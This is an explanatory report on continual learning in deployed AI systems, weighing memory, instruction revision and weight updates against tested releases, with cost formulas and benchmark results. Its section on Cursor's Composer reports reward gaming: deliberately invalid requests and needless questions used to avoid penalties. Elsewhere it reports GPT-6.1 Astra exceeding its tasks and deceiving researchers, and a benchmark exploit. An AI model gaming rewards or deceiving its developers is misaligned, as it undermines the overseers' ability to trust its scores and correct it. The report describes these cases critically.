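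In a December 2025 essay, Patel predicts that the first lab to release a continual-learning product would not keep its lead for long, because other labs would soon work out how the product worked and copy it. Earlier advantages that people expected to compound, such as data from chat users, have done little to reduce competition between labs. A developer could still lock in customers whose agents had learned their business, even if rivals' models were just as good for a new buyer.

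### Could better memory do the same job?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025). Lambert thinks that if developers just keep scaling up existing systems, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free" (quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*). With enough context and a good memory, a frozen model could look up what an employee would have learned. If that is right, the insurer can keep the weights it tested and still get most of the benefit of learning.

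The arithmetic gives Lambert's view some support. Models measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Transformer reported in early 2026 that several models had context windows of one to two million tokens. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of reading and writing a day, two million tokens hold about 67 working days. Fifteen million would hold 500 days, more than most people need to become good at a job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts, combined with high-quality summaries and detailed documentation, could replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

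Patel replied in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that one problem is the computer memory a long context takes up. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token in the context needs 320 kilobytes, so two million tokens would need 640 gigabytes, more than four times as much as the model's weights. Training compresses what it takes from each token about 35 million times more tightly. Patel accepts, though, that researchers already have workable ways to shrink the context and that memory is probably not the main obstacle.

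Some solutions would make the two kinds of system less distinct. *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (McDermott, 2026) describes methods that replace the growing store of context with a small neural network of fixed size, which trains itself as the model reads. Current versions either hold too little information or take too much computation to update. If they improve, models with better memory will also change some of their own weights in use.

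Patel also objects that notes can't convey every skill, as in the saxophone lesson, and that frozen models don't learn from the work they do. By Patel's estimate, running models for customers takes 30–50% of a lab's computing power. This does almost nothing to improve the models, although customers' work reveals their real mistakes. The objection about notes is weaker for insurance claims than for music because most of a claims handler's work is already in writing, though it is stronger for judgments that a good handler makes but can't explain.

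But Patel concedes that changing the weights has its own difficulty. A model can learn from a few examples within a session, whereas training needs a great many. The products that learn from use so far, such as Cursor's frequently updated Tab model, learn one thing from millions of users and nothing specific to each user. Patel sees promise in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is the model with a long session in its context and the student is the same model without that session. The student attempts a task, and training moves its prediction of each token closer to the teacher's. If this works, the student acts as if it remembered the session, and nobody has to score its answers.

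Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs-up, and have the week's lessons trained into the underlying model. The thumbs-up would apply to the work, not to the change in the weights. Unless someone tested the new weights before customers used them, the system would be modifying itself in the way that worries cautious buyers.

Both sides have conceded some points. In a June 2026 comment on another of Patel's essays on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Lambert agreed that solving continual learning "would be great" and that some of Patel's criticisms were reasonable. But Lambert still thinks labs should build on what their models do well, because nobody can predict when a scientific breakthrough will come. According to Transformer, Lambert also fears that continual learning could give companies a fast, personalized feedback loop that repeats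 the harms of social media, and would rather they not offer one to the public for now.

Patel replied that the current approach clearly works and it makes sense for labs to keep scaling it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the economic reason, which is that a developer can train a model very inefficiently and still make a large profit by spreading the cost over billions of sessions. Frozen models could therefore dominate sales for years even if Patel is right about what they lack. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

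## The case for fixed goals with tested updates

A developer can learn from its customers' work without selling a system that modifies itself. It can collect the mistakes that thousands of copies make, train a better version in-house, test it and then release it to all customers. People who hold this middle view expect competition to favor developers that improve their systems quickly between releases but sell stable products that keep the same goals from one version to the next.

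### Learning in the workshop

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) separates the process that improves AI from the services that AI provides. In people, learning and working go together because the same brain does both. But an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and a trained model can work without learning anything. A translation service, for example, doesn't need to include the tools for building a better one. If the two are separate, the developer can use far more computing power for training than a single service could, and can release each version as a fixed, thoroughly tested system.

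Drexler's example is the self-driving car. A car that learned only from its own trips would have to make every mistake itself. If $N$ cars send their experience to one developer, the developer gathers it $N$ times as fast and spreads the cost of training across all of them. If the developer also fixes each new kind of error soon after it first occurs, each car has only about a $1/N$ chance of being the first to make it.

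Copies of an AI system don't need to change themselves to get the benefit Patel expects from pooling experience. A claims agent that encountered a rare type of fraud could report it to the developer, who could use the next update to train every copy to recognize it.

Drexler concludes that businesses have little reason to build self-modifying agents, because customers pay for services, and a development process that can produce new services on request already offers whatever such an agent could. Drexler still expects someone to build one unless others prevent it, because so many people want to. This argument is mainly about very powerful general agents and applies less to a claims agent that rewrites its own fraud checklist.

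This case's account of how updates are built fits today's AI developers well. Claude writes 80% of the code at Anthropic, up from less than 5% before the company previewed Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. Releases are also coming faster. According to Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), OpenAI released a much more powerful version of its programming model Codex less than two months after the previous one, whereas gaps of six months or a year used to be common.

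Pooling works less well for the local knowledge that Patel describes, such as how one laboratory prepares its slides. The customer's own system has to store that knowledge.

### Memory first, weights later

Gradient Flow forecast in 2026 that continual learning would arrive in two stages. In the first, which has already begun, systems keep useful memories, study records of their past work and propose changes to their instructions, and a person approves each change after testing. Such changes are cheap, and people can read and reverse them. If a handler overturned one of the claims agent's decisions, for example, the agent would draft a new instruction, and a supervisor would check how it affected old claims before accepting it. The overturned claim would then be added to the tests for future changes.

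The newsletter expects routine weight updates to come later because businesses don't yet trust them. Businesses would first want to know how to keep out bad or malicious data, protect privacy, keep the model from forgetting what it has learned, and return to an earlier version. The newsletter guesses that such updates will start in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback. Programming gives this kind of feedback because code either passes its tests or fails.

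An experiment in *Learning on the Job* (2026) supports the first half of the forecast. An agent with frozen weights stored lessons from its task outcomes and later corrections. Running on Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The result shows that memory can deliver much of what buyers want from learning, but it does not show that buyers will keep a person at the approval step.

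Notes are also harder to test than they look. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a check can cover current and earlier kinds of task, but a shared note also affects kinds that have not come up yet. If the claims agent learned from food-spoilage claims to distrust handwritten receipts, it might later reject honest travel claims from places where handwritten receipts are normal. The insurer could reduce this risk by restricting each note to the type of claim it came from.

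### How often to update

The best time between updates depends on what an update costs and how quickly the old version goes out of date. A deliberately simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose each update costs $C$, including training, testing and staff time. Just after an update, the system loses nothing through being out of date. Each day after that, the daily loss grows by $d$. If the deployer updates every $T$ days, the daily loss climbs steadily from zero to $dT$, so it averages $dT/2$. Spreading the cost of the update over the same period adds $C/T$ a day, which makes the average daily cost

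$$A(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

Waiting longer reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{C}{T^2} + \frac{d}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{d}}$$

If $d$ = $200, then, for example, two more claims go wrong each day than the day before, at $100 each. The daily losses of a large insurer that decides 18,000 claims a day would grow at about this rate if its error rate rose by a third of a percentage point a month, as in the earlier example of the changing claims.

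| Cost of one update | Best interval | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | 300 days | $60,000 |
| $90,000 | 30 days | $6,000 |
| $2,500 | 5 days | $1,000 |

If an update costs a hundredth as much, the best interval between updates is a tenth as long. Cheaper testing therefore brings a tested product closer to one that learns continuously and reduces a self-modifying rival's advantage. Different sectors should settle on different intervals, because the cost of changing a model and the speed at which its work changes vary widely. Different parts of one system should also have different intervals. An insurer might approve new notes every few days and new weights once a year, which fits Gradient Flow's forecast.

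Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, study a more general version of this trade-off. They prove an upper limit on how many updates are worth making over a given period, and sometimes the best number is zero. The same is true in the simple model if the insurer plans to replace its whole system soon. If the replacement is $R$ days away, one update halfway through saves $dR^2/4$, which exceeds the update's cost $C$ only if $R$ is more than $2\sqrt{C/d}$. For a $9 million update, that is about 424 days, so an insurer that expects to switch systems within a year would lose money by updating the old one.

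The simple model and *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) both treat a new version as completely up to date. But if testing takes 30 days, the new version is 30 days behind when it reaches customers. With $d$ at $200, this delay adds $6,000 a day no matter how often the insurer updates, which doubles the total in the $90,000 case. A self-modifying system avoids the delay, which may be its best advantage over tested updates, especially against fraudsters who change their methods every week.

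### Rare failures, slow decline and sudden change

The formula also leaves out rare but severe failures. Suppose one proposed update in ten has a serious fault, and tests catch 95% of these. About one update in 200 then reaches customers with a serious fault. An insurer that updates every 300 days would expect one such failure every 164 years, but one that updates every five days would expect one in less than three years. If each failure costs $10 million, every update carries an expected loss of $50,000. This hardly matters for a $9 million update, but it raises the cost of a $2,500 update to $52,500 and its best interval from 5 days to about 23. Cheaper tests would barely shorten that interval. The insurer would need tests that miss fewer faults or a way to limit the damage, perhaps by trying each update on a few claims first. Frequent updates may also be smaller and so less likely to fail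 badly.

Many small updates can also add up to a decline that no single test detects. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for software that diagnoses patients. They scored each version on the share of sick people it identified and the share of healthy people it cleared. A new version passed if it was better on one score and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. The simulated manufacturer kept submitting versions that were 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which score got worse.

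Each version can pass if it is compared only with the one before it, but every two updates lower both scores by 1.25 points, so both would be 10 points lower after 16 updates. Feng and colleagues largely prevented this decline by comparing each new version with every version approved so far, which did little to hinder good updates. However, their guarantees depend on the patient population staying much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that earlier safeguards of this kind can fail when the data shift over time. This could affect an insurer, which updates its agent because its claims are changing.

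Systems don't always go out of date steadily, either. A new law can make an agent wrong about thousands of claims overnight, and then nothing important may change for months. The insurer should update as soon as the law changes and save its money during the quiet months. It could retrain whenever it detects a change in the data. But Regol and colleagues found that methods that do this retrain far too often when retraining is expensive, because they ignore its cost. Their own method forecasts how well the old and new models would perform and weighs the difference against the cost of retraining. It beat the existing methods on seven datasets, though they acknowledge that a business usually has only a few past versions to learn from and may not know what its errors cost.

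### Can approval keep up?

An insurer that updates its agent every five days has to approve 73 updates a year. At $100 an hour, all of the $2,500 for each update would pay for 25 hours of work, which isn't long to look for a subtle change in how the agent treats doubtful claims. Supervisors may also check less carefully after approving dozens of harmless updates.

Some people doubt that competition will leave humans in the process at all. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that act on their own will have an economic advantage over those that need human approval for every action. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a similar objection to Drexler in Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), writing that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. But approving updates takes far less work than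 approving every action. The large insurer's agent would decide 90,000 claims between one five-day update and the next.

Drexler answers that people can set the objectives of AI research and monitor its results from outside without slowing it down. But this applies to basic research, whose products don't affect the world directly. Drexler expects many applications to need extensive human involvement, and a claims agent is an application. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an argument that people's capacity to verify AI must grow along with its abilities, for example through tools that condense an agent's behavior into signals that experts can reliably process. If those tools don't improve as fast as the updates, approval will become a less reliable check.

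Safety checks can block a release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI was clearly in a hurry, having already launched three other models that month. But this was a major release from a company with its own safety researchers, and a small change to an insurer's checklist would get much less attention.

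People will probably rely mostly on automatic tests to approve small changes, while checking the tests themselves and a sample of the results. If the system also writes its own updates, this starts to look like self-modification. The main remaining difference is that the system can't change or skip the tests.

### Can knowledge change while goals stay the same?

The middle view also assumes that an update can add knowledge without changing goals. A note about how a repair firm writes its dates does that. But suppose handlers correct the claims agent mostly for paying too much, because complaints about rejected claims go to another department. The agent might learn to reject a claim whenever it is in doubt. This rule looks like a lesson from experience, but it contradicts the insurer's instruction to pass doubtful claims to a person. A supervisor could spot the rule in a list of proposed notes,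 but would have no note to read if the developer had instead trained the weights on the same corrections.

GPT-6.1 Astra may be a case of abilities and aims changing together. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, but that in testing it went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive the company's researchers. The training that made it more independent might have caused this behavior, or the two might be unrelated.

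Ngo also questions whether learning will happen only during development. Competition might favor a system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because its developer wouldn't have to retrain it. Such a system would learn during use, so Drexler's separation between training and use would no longer hold. Fan and colleagues, whose model edited its own weights, call that separation "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". Even if they are right, a developer could keep training and use separate because its customers want a product that doesn't change after testing.

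A developer that can't separate goals from knowledge can still test both. Before each release, it can check how the new version behaves when following its written goals is difficult or requires a sacrifice. But these tests cost money too. If they raised the cost of an update from $2,500 to $90,000, the best interval between updates in the simple model would go from 5 days back to 30.

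## How much a system gains by learning after release

An update is worth testing only if it makes the system noticeably better. Companies and researchers have measured gains ranging from almost nothing to a halving of errors, depending on the task and what the system is allowed to change.

Cursor has published one of the few results from a product in daily use, its AI code editor. The company trains its coding model, Composer, on how customers respond to the model's output, and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

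### Training a coding model on its customers

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current model in its editor and turns their responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights to make the rewarded behavior more likely. Before release, it tests the new version to check that nothing has become significantly worse. One test, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers' work. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the process.

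Speed helps because training works best on data from the same version of the model that is being trained. Data from an older version would make training harder and more likely to push a habit past the point where it is useful. Live data also come from real customers, whereas developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions.

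Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among customers who let the editor choose their model. The agent's code stayed in customers' projects 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. If customers had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, a 2.28% increase would bring that to about 82.

These gains are modest and come from the seller's own results. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many customers took part, how large the margin of error was, or how many updates produced the gains. The number of updates matters because an improvement from one day's training could lead to a much better product after a year, whereas the same improvement from months of training would be small.

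Programming also suits this method unusually well. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas an insurer may wait months to learn whether a claim was honest. The training signal is also noisy, so each update needs a huge amount of data. A claims agent that handled 1,000 claims a day, at 10,000 tokens each, would take 200 days to produce two billion tokens. A vendor could collect that much far faster by pooling many insurers' claims, but some local knowledge would be lost. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organizations.

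Like Cursor's Tab model, Composer doesn't count as self-modifying, because the company tests and releases each update. Its results therefore support the middle view at least as much as the case for self-modifying systems.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer twice found a way to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The model has to write a request in a particular format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid request, so the model learned to write an invalid one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which meant it could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

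The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Without a correction, the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

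Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real customers notice when their work isn't done. Customers would notice a model that refused to write code, but a model that avoided difficult edits could improve one of Cursor's own measures, the share of edits that customers keep, because the edits it still made would be the easy ones. An insurer that rewarded its claims agent for decisions that nobody overturned could have the same problem, because the agent could earn a perfect score by passing every difficult claim to a person.

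### Two dollars for a better set of instructions

Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues kept the weights of Llama 3.3 70B frozen and revised its written instructions instead (*Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution*, 2026). The model used past figures and news reports to forecast commodity prices, exchange rates and the popularity of Google searches. Almost all of the researchers work at Amazon Web Services, which sells access to AI models.

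In each round, the model made 16 forecasts with its current instructions. A second model, Claude Opus 5, read the forecasts, the news and what had happened, then rewrote the instructions. The researchers kept the new version only if it beat the old one on the same forecasts, and they scored the versions they kept on a fixed set of other cases. To measure how much of the improvement was real, they also set aside separate cases that they didn't use to choose between versions.

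The final instructions were about 900 words long. They reduced the model's error from 1.043 to 0.776, on a scale where a simple seasonal forecast scores about 1. The best specialized forecasting model scored 0.898. Each accepted revision cost about $2 in model use, and a full run, including the final evaluation, cost $50 to $100.

Nearly all of the gain came from the first revision. In each run, none of the 8 to 13 later attempts beat it. The measured gains were also two to three times as large on the cases used to choose between versions as on held-out cases. If an insurer chose its agent's new instructions by their results on last year's claims and then reported those same results, it could easily promise its managers twice the improvement they would get.

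The average combines very different results across tasks. The error for commodities halved, from 0.802 to 0.399, and the error for currencies fell by about a quarter. The error for Google searches rose from 1.274 to 1.422, so a business that needed only those forecasts would have got more accurate ones without the lesson.

If an update cost $2 and daily losses grew by $200 each day, the earlier formula for the best interval would give a revision every three and a half hours. But the formula assumes that each revision removes all the accumulated loss, and in this experiment the later revisions brought almost no improvement. The limit on the length of the instructions may be partly responsible. When Mombaerts and colleagues allowed instructions of up to 6,000 words, including computer code, the system accepted eight of twelve revisions, though its overall accuracy was about the same.

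Filtering what a system learns can matter more than the learning itself. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about databases and learns definitions and reporting conventions from earlier questions with verified answers. Learning raised the number of correct answers to new questions from 20 to 53 out of 146. Without the filter that decides which lessons to keep, the system got only 29 right, so the filter accounted for 24 of the 33 extra correct answers. Learning from another 146 questions then made the system slightly worse at the earlier ones, even though it had only added to its notes.

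### Do agents improve from one session to the next?

Each of these experiments covered one kind of work. Several 2026 benchmarks test learning more broadly, and on most of them, agents with frozen weights gain something from experience but miss most of the possible improvement.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sequences of related problems in six areas, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names. It scores better if it needs fewer searches, so it helps to work out the naming rules early. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

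They compared each system with a copy of itself that started every problem afresh. If $r_{\text{fresh}}$ is the copy's average score, $r_{\text{exp}}$ is the score with experience and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, the gain is

$$g = \frac{r_{\text{exp}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

The gain is the share of the available improvement that a system achieves. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context. With that gain, a system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience would reach about 55.

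Sonnet did worse, at 18.2%, when it kept its own notes instead of the full history. With GPT-5.4, one dedicated memory system matched the full history, while another achieved less than half the gain at more than three times the cost. The agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them. The results give some support to Lambert's hope that long contexts can replace much of what an employee learns, but each sequence had only tens of problems, and a claims agent would soon have too much history to fit in its context.

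The gains also varied by task. Claude Code achieved 65.1% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database questions. The top-ranked system barely improved at poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase or comparing medical studies.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses tasks that are closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. When agents got feedback after a failure and could try once more, the typical system passed another 5.3% of the levels. This gain overstates learning in one way, because retrying the same assignment is easier than applying a lesson to a new one.

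Agents also seem to benefit more from being told something than from finding it out themselves. *AhaBench* (2026), which uses mystery puzzles and a simulated vending business, concludes that experience helps but does not replace guidance.

A rising score may also show less learning than it appears to. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) examined an agent that moves databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL. After the agent stored 311 memories, its score for matching reference solutions rose from 0.141 to 0.155. Partway through, however, it switched all its work to a different strategy at once, so it had not learned which strategy suited which piece of work. A vendor could truthfully advertise this agent as self-improving even though customers might never notice such a small improvement.

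Learning makes the most difference when the work changes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studied software that predicts when a robot is about to fail at its task. After the robot switched to a new task, frozen versions, which had stopped learning, scored between 0.49 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In the first ten runs after the switch, the version that kept learning and the frozen version both scored 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, the learning version had reached 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the frozen one.

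It also beat a version that the researchers retrained on all past runs every 20 runs, but by only 0.031. It beat the frozen version by between 0.064 and 0.163, depending on the robot's model. Periodic retraining thus seems to have captured much of the benefit, which would suit a developer that sells tested updates.

### Notes or new weights?

Most of these benchmarks tested only memory and instructions. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared memory with weight updates on the same puzzles. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, but it made none of the three agent programs tested. In each puzzle, the agent must work out the rule that turns one grid of colored squares into another. Each example it asks for and each wrong answer uses one point of a 16-point budget, and a failed puzzle counts as using all 16.

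The agents worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, and each rule appeared several times, each time with a new grid. The researchers then stopped all learning and gave two tests, one with new grids for the familiar rules and one with 100 rules the agents had never seen. They measured how many fewer points each agent used than a copy that remembered nothing. If the copy used eight points on a puzzle and the agent used six, learning saved 25%.

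The table gives the savings for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. In the last two rows, a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, acted as its teacher.

| How the model learned | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its own notes | Nothing measurable | Nothing measurable |
| Replayed the examples it had paid for | 37% | Nothing measurable |
| Stored a tested program for each rule | 65% | Nothing measurable |
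| Used the teacher's notes, with expert guidance for both models | 34% | Nothing measurable |
| Trained its weights to imitate the teacher | 57% | 29% |

An agent can use notes and programs to handle familiar work if someone tells it what to store. Only the weight updates helped with unseen rules. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles, compared with 18 before training. The untrained model solved 31 in a simpler setup, so part of the gain came from learning to use the agent software. These results support Patel's argument that notes can't pass on every skill.

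Poor engineering caused some of the memory failures. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle type, but the software showed it only six notes per session and selected them before the next puzzle was known, so GLM received the right note on only 40 of 154 occasions. With expert guidance on writing, checking and reusing programs, GLM saved 74% on familiar rules. An insurer whose claims mostly repeat might do very well with a better way to store and retrieve rules.

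The weight updates also relied on a teacher that was much better at the puzzles than the student and had expert advice the student never saw. A product might lack such a teacher. Lenton and colleagues also tried training without a stronger teacher, including a form of the self-distillation that Patel considers promising, but those attempts failed. A developer of the best model on the market has no stronger model to learn from, although its customers' corrections might serve the same purpose.

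Pooling experience helped up to a point. The student's savings on unseen rules rose from 29% to 40% when it learned from two users with different puzzles, but were 39% with four users. The experiment is far too small to show how much a thousand copies of an agent could learn from one another, but it is consistent with Patel's later view that each extra copy adds less than the one before.

### Learning or upgrading?

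A deployer that wants a better system can also wait for the next release. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 133 in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, roughly twice the gap between those two models.

The index measures general ability, so a model that learned which repair firms pad their invoices would not score any higher on it. Epoch AI runs a more direct comparison using a board game, Earthborne Rangers. Models play the opening part of the game repeatedly, taking notes, and can achieve up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 attempts. Scores had risen over the previous year, but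 only because newer models started higher.

That changed within months. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned. The models still learned only by taking notes, so the improvement in their ability to learn came from new releases. A deployer that skipped those releases to protect what its old model had learned would have missed that improvement.

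While Cursor was making small gains by training Composer 1.5 on live use, it was building a successor, Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "major improvement" over earlier versions on CursorBench, with a score of 61.3. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model, and trained it extensively on code. Lessons stored only in Composer 1.5's weights would not have carried over, although Cursor could train the new model on the same customer data.

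In the forecasting experiment, however, upgrading alone did not reduce the average error. Without the learned instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the same error as the much older Llama model, 1.043. With the instructions written for Llama, Claude's error fell to 0.807. Because the instructions were in plain text, Mombaerts and colleagues could give them to a newer model, so a business that learns this way doesn't have to choose between learning and upgrading.

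For the insurer, the better choice depends on why its agent makes mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes a day, 60 through poor reasoning and 40 because it doesn't know the insurer's customers, suppliers and policies well enough. Upgrading to a new release that halves the reasoning mistakes prevents 30, while a learning system that halves the knowledge mistakes prevents 20, so upgrading is better. After two such releases, 15 reasoning mistakes are left. A third release would prevent seven or eight of those, fewer than the 20 mistakes that learning would still prevent.

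## What it costs to change a deployed model

Preventing those 20 mistakes a day is worthwhile only if the new training doesn't cause more mistakes elsewhere. It often does, because a model uses the same weights for many tasks. Training adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the new examples, regardless of how this affects the other tasks.

### How new training erases old skills

Suppose a very simple fraud detector gives each claim a suspicion score

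$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the receipt is handwritten, $x_2$ is 1 if it comes from a certain repair firm, and each is otherwise 0. Both weights start at zero, so the detector trusts everyone. The insurer then discovers that the firm has been sending false handwritten receipts, and trains the detector to score them 1. The two weights share the blame for the error equally, so training raises them equally and stops at $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$. The firm's receipts now score 1, as they should. But an honest traveler's handwritten receipt, which used to score 0, now scores 0.5, although the new data contained no travel claims at all.

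That is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. With $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, the detector would have caught the firm without flagging travelers, but nothing in the new data favored that solution over the other.

The most thorough remedy is to train a new model on the old and new data together. Bell and colleagues cite estimates that this costs tens of millions of dollars for a model on the scale of GPT-4.5. Many organizations compromise by retraining fully every month or year and making smaller updates in between, according to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI and personal data.

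### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. If the insurer had included some honest handwritten receipts, training would have had to bring $w_1$ back to zero. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls replay the most effective remedy but points out that the original training data are rarely available. An insurer that rents a model, for example, does not have the data it was originally trained on.

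A language model can generate a substitute for its original training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, prompted a small Llama model with only the marker that opens a text, and it produced a medical abstract, a piece about Cinderella and some computer code, much like its training data. They then trained it on Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalizing any change in its predictions on the text it had generated. The model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on science and general-knowledge tests.

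Replay works only if the model has room for more. A model can store roughly two to four bits per weight. When Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on so much text that it was nearly full, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run, so the models a business would choose for routine claims may be the worst at absorbing new information. Larger models forgot less in these experiments, though *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes earlier work in which forgetting increased with size between one billion and seven billion weights.

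The benefit of replay can also be small. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained a model on official clinical guidelines and measured its average score on five unrelated tests. The score fell by 1.9 points without replay and by 1.4 with it. With a larger set of training material, it fell by 4.7 points without replay and by 4.5 with it. In both cases, the model trained with replay learned less about the guidelines.

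### Keeping the changes small

A developer can instead penalize changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. In the fraud detector, if changes to $w_1$ were penalized, training would mostly change $w_2$. This is harder with billions of weights because, as *MSSR* (2026) notes, the developer needs a reliable estimate of how important each one is.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep changes small without such a penalty. Fine-tuning pushes a model toward answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to give good answers that it already gives sometimes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small Qwen model both ways on math, science questions and the use of software tools. When the two versions did equally well on the new task, the one trained by reinforcement learning had kept its old abilities nearly intact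 and the other had lost a good deal. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers had drifted, which they measured on the new task by

$$D = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. If the claims agent used to approve a certain claim 90% of the time, a shift to 85% gives a drift of about 0.01, and a shift to 50% gives 0.37.

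In the language models, drift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In other models, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy. They trained a model with four billion weights on five recent tasks in a row: questions from medical books, navigation, math, puzzles and financial charts. They also developed a way to choose which weights to protect that takes little compute, by picking those that changed most during earlier training. The table shows accuracy on the five tasks and the average score on a set of general tests, on which the model scored 59.5 before this training.

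| Training method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with protected weights | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning alone lost 11 to 14 points, less than fine-tuning but far too much for a product. Protecting weights reduced the loss to about two points. When Luo and colleagues protected a random set of the same size, accuracy after all five tasks was only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters a great deal. They also argue that drift on the old tasks causes forgetting, and that drift on the new task predicts forgetting well only when the tasks are similar. An insurer that closely monitored its agent on food-spoilage claims could miss worsening performance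 on travel claims.

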